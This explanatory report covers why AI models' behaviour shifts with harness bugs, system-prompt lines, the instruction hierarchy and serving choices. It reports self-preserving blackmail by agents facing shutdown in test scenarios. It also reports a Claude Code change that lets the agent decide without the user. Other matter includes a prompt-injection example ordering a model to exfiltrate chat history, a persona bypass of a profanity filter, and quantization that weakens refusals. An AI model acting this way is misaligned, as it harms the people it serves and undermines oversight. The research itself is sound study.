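OpenAI had faced similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. It assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week and moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, about six months before Anthropic promised to do the same for more of its staff. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small causes rather than a single large one.

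The clearest harness problem was compaction, in which Codex replaces a long history with a summary. OpenAI confirmed in evaluations that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and more sessions used compaction over time. Part of the decline may therefore have come from heavier use of compaction rather than a new bug. OpenAI changed the feature to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning for users.

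The team also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse, and found a sampling bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It tested two months of prompt changes and concluded that they had not caused a regression. Anthropic's length limit had also passed its first tests, so that conclusion depends on how well the evaluations detect regressions.

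The inquiry missed at least one fault. A security measure in a Codex release of 1 October 2025 changed the environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) for programs that Codex launched. On some computers, those programs then fell back to a slower method without an error message. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates the report of the cause to 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

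OpenAI had evaluated every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards, including those with the fault, which first shipped in 0.43. Fitch explains that the fault appeared only in release builds and with certain environment settings, so a test machine configured differently would have behaved normally.

Claude Code lost another useful behaviour on 1 July 2026, this time by design. It had previously waited for an answer when it asked the user a question. From version 2.1.198, it could continue without one after 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). Anthropic updated the documentation only afterwards, so a programmer who stepped away could return to find that Claude had made the decision alone.

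## Why can one line of a system prompt change so much?

A line in the system prompt affects every token of every reply, and companies train their models to obey it. It can also change far more than it mentions, because a short phrase can make the model imitate a certain kind of writer, including that writer's opinions. How much it changes depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. One line lowered Claude Code's performance on an evaluation by about 3%, while a handful of lines helped lead Grok to praise Hitler.

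### How a small push adds up

The system prompt influences every token the model generates, so a line that changes each token's probabilities only slightly can still change the reply a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.01% chance of starting an insult at each token, and a new line raises this to 0.1%. In a 200-token reply, the chance of at least one insult rises from about 2% to about 18% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02 and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18).

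This sum leaves out how the first insult affects the rest of the reply, and in human writing one insult often leads to another. The blogger thezvi suggested in *No, Grok, No* that something like this happened to Grok in July 2025, because after a few statements of one kind, a model predicts what a source of such statements would write next, "and that gets super ugly".

A user's message has the same effect within one conversation. The operator's line is in everybody's.

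### How a phrase calls up a character

A language model learns from text by many kinds of author, and it has to continue each text in keeping with whoever seems to have written it. A simple way to picture this is as a mixture of characters c:

p(y | s, x; θ) = Σ p(c | s, x; θ) × p(y | c, s, x; θ)

The first term is the probability of each character given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the reply if that character were writing it. A real model need not contain such a list of characters, but this picture explains why short phrases can have such large effects.

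In a simplified case, a chatbot writes as one of two characters, a careful reference writer (98% probability) or a provocative forum poster (2%). The operator then adds a phrase that is 50 times as common in the poster's writing as in the reference writer's. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the poster are multiplied by 50, from 2:98 to 100:98, so the poster's probability rises to just over half. The poster's vocabulary, grudges and jokes about surnames all become more likely, although the phrase mentions none of them. Most phrases favour one character far less strongly, and training pushes chatbots hard towards the careful writer, which is presumably why most prompt edits have no dramatic effect.

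In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rank four patients for an organ transplant. When the user said in an ordinary message that they were Black, Gemini wrote standard English and ranked the patients A, B, C, D. When the system prompt instead included the same identity and an instruction to answer in keeping with it, Gemini replied in a caricature of Black American dialect ("A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants") and ranked them A, C, B, D, though nobody had asked for dialect or a different order.

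Users can also prompt a chatbot to adopt a persona. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce a request for Grok to translate a post about deadly rains in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added. Grok complied, and the researchers count this as a safety failure because the persona bypassed the profanity filter.

### The instruction hierarchy

Companies train models to resolve conflicts between instructions by ranking them according to their source, a scheme known as the instruction hierarchy. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues reproduce the ranking that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which system messages rank highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier output, and the results of tools such as web search.

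In one example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night. One search result contains the score, and another contains an order to ignore previous instructions and email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model should report the score and ignore the order, since a web page has no authority over it. Commercial products usually split the top level of authority in two, with the company that made the model above the operator who builds an application on it.

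Models learn this ranking in training. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 work was the first to use training to solve the problem. It trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conversations in which instructions from different levels conflicted, first with example replies and then by rewarding good ones. A model trained this way learns to weigh an instruction by its source, largely regardless of whether the instruction is good.

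The scheme exists mainly to protect operators from users and from hostile web pages. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the intended result, in which a strong system prompt stops many attacks before they start. This assumes that the operator's text is trustworthy. If that text is the problem, the same training makes the model less likely to follow a user who tries to correct it. In May 2025, when people told Grok that its reply was off-topic, it apologized and then continued to discuss white genocide. Model makers set some limits that no operator may override, but a ban on copyright infringement, for example, doesn't stop a chatbot from repeatedly changing the subject.

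When a line in the system prompt conflicts with a user's request, the user also usually can't see that line, whereas they can see a bad message of their own and take it back.

Models do not follow the ranking reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to the user. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) introduces a test based on the prompts of real applications, with 239 handwritten cases in which the user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it. Another 504 cases include examples of unrelated tasks, meant to distract the model. A model that does well on such a test follows its operator's rules, as most operators want, but users would also find it harder to get that model to ignore a bad line in the system prompt.

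This unreliability probably undermines good instructions more than harmful ones, because a model has to follow a safety instruction nearly every time but can cause a scandal by following a harmful one only occasionally.

The usual hierarchy also doesn't settle conflicts inside a single message, because it ranks whole messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a privilege number to each instruction, so that two sentences in the same message can have different ranks. As far as anyone outside xAI knows, Grok's prompt had no such ranking in July 2025, so the instruction to match the tone of a post and the instruction to substantiate its claims presumably had equal authority.

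### Does the same information weigh more in the system prompt?

*Position is Power* tried to measure this. The researchers tested six models released in 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave each model an audience from a list of 50 demographic groups, such as socialists or Christians, and had it describe all 50 groups to that audience. A second program scored each description for negative sentiment.

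The bias for each group described was its highest score across audiences minus its lowest. If centrists scored highest, at 0.7, when the audience was socialist and lowest, at 0.1, for some other audience, the bias for centrists would be 0.6. The final figure was the average bias over all the groups for identities stated in the system prompt, minus the same average for identities stated in the user's message.

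| Company | Smaller model | Extra bias | Larger model | Extra bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

Every model except GPT-4o mini showed more bias when the system prompt described the user than when the user gave the same description, and the gap was wider in each company's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand", but it gave a bland account of people in the middle of the political spectrum when the user wrote the equivalent of "I am a nationalist".

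However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt named the identity and told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only named it. That extra instruction may explain some of the gap, perhaps a lot of it. A cleaner test would put identical sentences in both places. The study is better evidence that one vague sentence can change what a model writes about third parties than that the sentence's position causes the change.

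The researchers also had the models rank candidates for resources in 40 scenarios and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The two transplant rankings above order one of the six pairs of patients differently, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In five of the six models, identities in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than identities in the user's message did, although the same confound applies here.

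### The New York Times replay

In September 2025, The New York Times published the closest thing to a controlled experiment on Grok's prompt edits. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. They examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

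According to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That leaves only a few of the 41 answers unchanged.

Some of Grok's answers changed completely. The Decoder reports that with the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The lines xAI had added to the prompt were about media bias and political incorrectness and did not mention violence. On 8 July Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea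 "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers moved sharply to the left after the first update following the Hitler posts, then moved back within days. That update is probably the one in which xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line late on 8 July. If so, the shift to the left is the best outside evidence that the line affected Grok's politics. The cause of the reversal by 11 July is less clear. xAI restored the "politically incorrect" permission at about that time, but The Decoder also describes new instructions that day to act more independently and not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

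The replay changes the system prompt s but keeps the questions the same, so it can isolate the prompt's effect, provided that the reporters used one model throughout. An audit of successive releases, such as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, can show that Grok changed but not why, since the weights and the prompt may both be new. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so if the reporters had switched models to match the dates, the comparison between 6 and 11 July would mix the effects of the weights and the prompt.

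The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the slant came largely from the prompt. "Neutral" needs some care, though, because the Times noted, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), that studies find most major chatbots lean left. Results also depend on how the questions are built. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 and found that questions made from templates put both models systematically further from neutral than questions written by a language model. This should affect comparisons between prompts on the same 41 questions less than claims about where the centre is.

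xAI is unlikely to have intended the leftward moves. The Times took them as a sign of the limits on Musk's control, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the paper that Grok was "not that easy to control", since it criticised Musk every day. Perhaps instructions to be independent and sceptical made Grok express some of its trained opinions more strongly. Some of the moves could also be chance, and running the same prompt twice would help show how many of the 41 answers change for that reason.

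The replay can't reproduce everything that reached Grok on X, where the public bot's input also included the surrounding thread and search results. xAI's explanation of Grok 4's odd answers, which Willison reproduces, involves web searches that a list of old prompts wouldn't capture. Shortly before the July failure, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Another user noted that the published prompt had not changed and suspected that the search system was responsible. Most importantly, the July code update added instructions outside the published prompt, so we can learn about Grok's everyday politics from replaying published prompts, but very little about the 8 July failure.

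### The same instruction on different models

If models learn to obey the operator through training, models trained differently should differ in how they obey. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice, including whether sunscreen causes skin cancer.

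| Model | False answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 |
| Grok Beta | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 |

Overall, 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. Ten questions is a small sample. No ordinary company would write such an instruction by accident, so the study measures obedience to an openly malicious operator. Grok was no more obedient than three of its rivals on this test. Cyprus Mail's *It’s too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) points out that users of such a chatbot would not see the instructions.

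Much the same team later tested whether users could get false health claims out of six consumer apps, running 90 prompts in late November 2025. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, by Modi, Alex and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini often did when the request was disguised, for instance as a story. ChatGPT refused users every time, whereas GPT-4o had always obeyed its operator in the earlier study. The instruction hierarchy predicts this difference, but the models were newer, the requests were different and the apps had their own filters, so the difference can't be attributed to the hierarchy alone.

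An experiment with subtler instructions found even larger differences. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* used a fictional office in which a model working as an agent faces being shut down by an executive and learns that the executive is having an affair. The test counts how often the model resorts to blackmail. The experimenters then added three lines to the system prompt saying, in effect, that any strategy was acceptable. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* gives these results for five small models:

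| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the permissive lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

The lines resemble the encouragement that developers give to agents, and they had no effect on three of the five models. The sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, extended the work to 22 models, with up to five versions of the instructions and 100 runs of each. A line asking the model not to jeopardise human safety cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 95% to 10%. DeepSeek Chat's rate was 74% with the same line and 72% without it.

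The safety line's effect also varied with the task. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, it cut leaks of secrets from 54% to 12% but blackmail only from 99% to 64%. An operator who tested the line only on leaks would have thought it worked well.

Five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0% or 1% whatever the instructions. They may be much better behaved, or they may have recognised the test, as one commenter suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did identify the scenario as a test in its replies, so these scores may overstate how well the models would resist a permissive prompt in real work.

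Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the full set of July instructions would have done the same to other companies' chatbots. thezvi was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. thezvi gave this opinion before xAI had disclosed the retired instructions, and it has held up reasonably well, since xAI later blamed other lines. The blackmail results make it plausible that the same text could have little effect on one model and greatly change how another behaves.

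### Why lines interact

Testing each line by itself can miss a dangerous combination, even if the lines have no special connection. The reason is that effects on a model's output tend to add up in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and not in percentages. Suppose that hateful replies start at log-odds of −6 and that each of two lines adds 3. (The numbers are invented.)

| Prompt | Log-odds | Chance of a hateful reply |
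|---|---|---|
| Neither line | −6 | 0.2% |
| Line A only | −3 | 4.7% |
| Line B only | −3 | 4.7% |
| Both lines | 0 | 50% |

An engineer who adds only line A, or only line B, and reads 20 replies has a 38% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With both lines in the prompt, half the replies fail. Removing either line from the full prompt cuts the failure rate from 50% to 4.7%, so an ablation makes each line look like the cause. Both tests are accurate, but the first measures a line's effect on its own, while the ablation measures its effect when the other line is present.

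*Model Hypnosis* (2026) found that the effects of cues in a prompt were largely additive in log-odds across its main experiments. In one experiment, the prompt had three slots, each filled with one of two animal names, and the researchers measured the model's output for all eight combinations. Some of the variation that adding the separate effects didn't explain depended on particular pairs of cues, and some on all three together.

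Real instructions may interact more strongly than animal names because they can change each other's meaning. The retired instructions to match a thread's tone and not to repeat a post may have interacted this way in July, since following both meant writing new material in the same tone.

Deleting lines from a system prompt can also change a chatbot's behavior. Wyatt Walls, the user who had posted screenshots of Grok's prompt in February, doubted in July that the "politically incorrect" line was the cause. In a post that thezvi quotes, Walls pointed out that a much larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings about X posts and search results. If that is right, the retired instructions were added to a prompt that had just lost some of its protection, and they might have done less damage a week earlier.

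Testing every combination of instructions quickly becomes impractical. The eleven retired instructions and the published "politically incorrect" line could each be present or absent, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible prompts. At 20 replies each, that means generating and judging about 82,000 replies. It takes less work to start from the failure and search for a set of words whose removal makes it go away. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) did this for news headlines that led models to write right-leaning articles. One headline produced such articles 80% of the time in both LLaMA and OLMo, but the words responsible differed between the two models.

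The effect of a line can depend on the model's weights as well as on the lines around it. Gwern's *System Prompts 2025* describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models could not do even the simplest copyediting of blog posts. The user had pasted in an old system prompt written for ChatGPT, which made Claude say almost nothing.

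## Why do the same weights behave differently on different servers?

Companies run models with different chips, number formats, templates and settings, so two servers that load the same weights can answer the same prompt differently. Some of these differences are random and leave average quality unchanged. Others make a model noticeably worse, and a few make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Researchers can run such a model themselves and compare it with a company's service, which they can't do with Claude or Grok 4.

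### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and gets 1,000 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

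The number formats used in practice usually keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for each token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, when the correct total was zero.

These errors are usually far too small to change which token the sampler picks. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the two replies can diverge from that token onwards.

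### How other people's requests change a reply

Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got the same result every time. It argues that engineers are mostly wrong to blame the varying order, as they often do, on the many cores of a graphics chip, which may finish their work in a different order each time.

The order of addition depends on how many requests share a batch. If the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for its share of the requests. If it is small, the software splits each sum across several cores so that none sit idle, then adds up the partial totals. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same mechanism. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes from one user to another.

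Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fixed order made the server slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.

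Mixture-of-experts models have a second source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts, and each expert may have room for only a limited number of tokens. *DiFR* (2025) points out that other people's requests can then affect which experts process a user's token.

Queens is in New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and none of this is a regression. But the variation means a changed reply is weak evidence of a changed model, even at temperature zero.

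Real bugs can also depend on the batch, as Claude's top-k fault did. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) describes one that its authors reported to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The bug appeared only when the server handled a request whose beginning had already been processed in the same step as a longer new prompt, so testing one request at a time would not have revealed it.

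### Storing numbers in fewer bits

When a company quantizes a model's weights to four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If those values run from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.31 and 0.37 both become 0.35. Real software limits this rounding error by giving each small group of weights its own scale.

A quantized server doesn't strictly run the same weights, because quantization changes them, but the model often keeps its name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization, context limits and added safety software among the differences between companies that offer the same nominal model.

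A server can also keep the weights unchanged but round the values in its key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. This saves memory in long conversations, when the cache gets large.

### Wrong templates and ignored settings

A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Special markers, arranged in a pattern called the chat template, show where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. If a server leaves out the marker that closes the user's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

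Most models come with a template inside the model file, but it can cause problems too. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to get Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to call tools as it does on Moonshot's own service. It advises vLLM users to choose copies of the model with a later version of the template.

A server can also ignore the settings a developer requests. Temperature T makes each token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at temperature 1, the second falls to about 0.012 at temperature 0.5. A server that ignores a request for 0.5 and uses 1 will pick the unlikely token about eight times as often.

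According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, misused sampling settings explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores people reported for Kimi K2 Thinking. In response, Moonshot made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering.

Changing the settings doesn't always make a clear difference. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes a test in which gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, answered difficult science questions with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

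### Two faults at OpenAI

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started writing gibberish. Developers reported nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an optimisation that introduced a bug. On some graphics chip configurations, the low-level programs that run the model produced incorrect results, so the model picked "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens.

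OpenAI's short explanation doesn't make clear whether the programs computed the wrong probabilities or made the wrong choices from correct probabilities. The fault was much easier to spot than the ones in Claude's sampler 18 months later. OpenAI identified it seven minutes after its first public notice and declared ChatGPT back to normal about seven and a half hours after that notice.

The second case involved routing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, which the company called an autoswitcher, to choose a model for each query. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He also promised to adjust how the router chose models, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to request more reasoning manually (statement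 reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Altman did not say which model handled the queries while the router was broken, but it was presumably a faster, weaker one. Anthropic's misrouting that month sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose, whereas OpenAI's router was meant to choose between models. The fault also can't explain all the disappointment with GPT-5, some of which Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) attributes to years of inflated promises by OpenAI and its competitors.

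### The same open model at different companies

Days after GPT-5's launch, a comparison of companies hosting gpt-oss-120b showed that the same model can score very differently on different hosts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, had the model take a 2025 mathematics competition 32 times on each host. In a chart that Willison reproduced, six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and the lowest host 36.7%.

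The competition has only 30 questions, so a host that scored 90.0% was one question behind the leaders. Amazon was three behind and Azure was four behind. Durner also notes in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that a different company came first on each of three benchmarks, and that later reports gave higher accuracies.

Moonshot AI found similar inconsistency in Kimi K2. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares how often each host's copy calls a tool when it should and whether the call has the right format. A single badly formatted call can derail an agent's task, so small differences matter more here than in ordinary chat. Moonshot later tested a range of hosts and found widespread gaps between their services and its own. The company sells access to Kimi and gains if customers distrust its competitors, but it published the tests for others to run.

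In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made a more careful comparison, using results from the official weights on its own servers as the reference. It repeated each test and counted a host as equal to the reference if the difference was within the margin of error.

- For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a tool-calling test, against 37% for the reference. Hosts differed in how they parsed and formatted the calls.
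- For GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the hosts with the strictest output limits scored half the reference or less on a hard science test, because the limit cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.
- For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts matched the reference.

The weakest hosts of the first two models produced about half as many tokens as the reference. This suggests that output limits and reduced reasoning are major causes, and both are easy to fix. The DeepSeek result also shows that companies can serve a large model on different systems without measurably losing accuracy.

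### Does quantization weaken refusals?

A quantized model that still does well on a maths test may have become more willing to help with something dangerous. Researchers usually test for this by sending harmful requests to the original model and the quantized copy, then counting how often each refuses.

The most worrying results come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, measured quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points, while refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of rounding weights to four bits. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. Refusal rates changed by less than three points in copies with five or more bits in a family of formats called GGUF.

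Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models, judged about 322,000 responses, and reached a much less alarming conclusion. Rounding to four bits with AWQ left the rate of successful harmful requests the same or lower in seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A higher temperature made vulnerable models much less consistent about what they refused, but quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

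Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for the disagreement. Kaya tested three small models, and four-bit rounding shifted the safety behaviour of two of them in opposite directions.

| Model | Test | Original | Four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Complied with requests disguised to avoid a refusal | 45.0% | 34.8% |
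| Qwen2.5-3B | Continued a harmful reply that the test had started | 18.0% | 24.2% |

The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test. The Llama copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not simply become safer. The size of Qwen2.5-3B's change is uncertain. An automated judge produced the figures in the table, but the increase was 19.4 points when measured with Kaya's own labels, with an error range of 6 to 33 points.

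To find out why the signs differed, Kaya treated the rounding error as something that could be scaled or reversed. If W is the original weights and E is the error that rounding adds, the four-bit copy is W + E. Kaya built further copies of the form

W + aE

with a equal to −1, ½ and 2. In both models, the change in behaviour grew roughly in proportion to a, and its estimate reversed sign when a was −1. Random errors of the same size pushed the models in both directions and averaged close to zero. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding and not just on how much rounding there was.

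This would explain why two audits can disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 and 21 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no clear change, and Kaya's GPTQ copy complied about 5 points less often. The two researchers used different prompts, so the tests may account for some of the difference. But knowing that a copy is a four-bit Llama isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse.

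Ordinary quality checks may not help either. At half the rounding error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, although its ability to predict ordinary text had barely changed. But Kaya found that no eight-bit copy changed either rate significantly after correction for the number of tests. The common four-bit format Q4_K_M also caused no significant shift in the two models Kaya tried it on, and Kadadekar found that it changed refusals by less than three points.

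Even the harmless eight-bit copies changed the judged outcome on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. Those changes cancelled out, so the overall rate stayed about the same. A single request that the original refused and the copy answered would therefore be very weak evidence of a change in the overall rate.

### Compressing the cache

Rounding the key-value cache can cause larger losses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven models and counted how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance. With a four-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B was almost unaffected at three bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at two.

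The reason seems to be that channels in the cache share one scale. In an invented example, one channel has values from 0 to 30 and another from 0 to 0.9. With a shared four-bit scale, the permitted values are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 30, so everything in the second channel becomes 0. If the model uses that channel to recognise harmful requests, it loses that information. Giving each channel its own scale would fix this. It would not help a model that keeps the information in the channels with the largest values, and Xu and colleagues did find that the best remedy varied between models.

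Their most practical test used vLLM with two of its eight-bit cache formats. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the coarser format and 7.1% with the finer one, compared with 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced eight-bit values. So Kaya's good results for eight-bit weights don't apply to every eight-bit setting.

Qwen's result may reflect general damage to the model more than a specific loss of safety. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* reports that an eight-bit cache also breaks reasoning models from the Qwen2 family, and that leaving the first layer uncompressed restores their accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen's refusals were most sensitive in that same layer. Mistral's result is better evidence that refusals can weaken while the model otherwise appears normal.

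Heavy compression can also leave a model largely unable to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With a two-bit cache, Yi-9B refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused.

### Batches, templates and refusals

Batching has a much smaller effect than quantization. In the first experiment in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), changing the batch appeared to affect 0.51% of safety answers and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Kadadekar then read 63 of the answers flagged as changed and judged that only 17 had really changed, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change.

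A larger test on 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more than others. Changes from compliance to refusal (159) outnumbered changes the other way (81). Kadadekar also reran 55 answers that had seemed sensitive to the batch. Twenty-two changed again on ordinary vLLM, and none did with a setting that fixes the order of addition. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused the changes, at least for the three small models tested.

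Templates are harder to study because a model without its usual markers may write nonsense. *ASCII Attack* (2026) compared Gemma 4 31B with and without its template. A program that searched for refusal phrases found a 52.5-percentage-point difference in refusal rates, three to six times the estimates from judges that assessed the content. The program had counted nonsense, which contains no refusal phrases, as compliance.

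Templates also affect how well developers can restore refusals that further training has damaged. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested repairs on models that complied with about 60% of harmful requests after such training. With several existing repair methods, models still complied with 40% to 70% of harmful requests when run on raw text instead of their own template. The paper's new method reduced compliance to single digits with the model's own template, but it also worked less well on raw text.

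## Would a fix in the weights have held?

Better training could probably have prevented the worst of Grok's replies in July 2025. It might not have prevented the replies in May, and it could not have repaired Claude's servers. A fix in the weights changes the model itself, so it applies in the app, in the API and in other companies' products. It also remains when someone deletes a line from the system prompt or restores an old template. OpenAI relied on cautionary instructions to make earlier models careful with users' data, but trained GPT-5.6 to be careful.

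The serving stack can still weaken a fix made in training. For example, compressing the cache or omitting the chat template can make a model comply with some requests it was trained to refuse. But these risks are smaller than the risk of relying on an instruction in the system prompt, which anyone with access to the file can delete.

### Training a prompt into the weights

If a system prompt produces good behaviour, a company can train the model to behave the same way without the prompt. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method, context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), partly because a prompt takes up some of the limited text a model can handle and uses computing power on every request.

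Training the model on the text of the prompt would not work, because the model would mostly learn to write similar prompts. The company wants the replies that the model gives after reading the prompt. So the old model, with weights θ, responds with the system prompt s in place, and a new model, with weights θ′, learns to give the same probabilities without it. Training minimises

average over x of KL( p(·|s, x; θ) ‖ p(·|x; θ′) )

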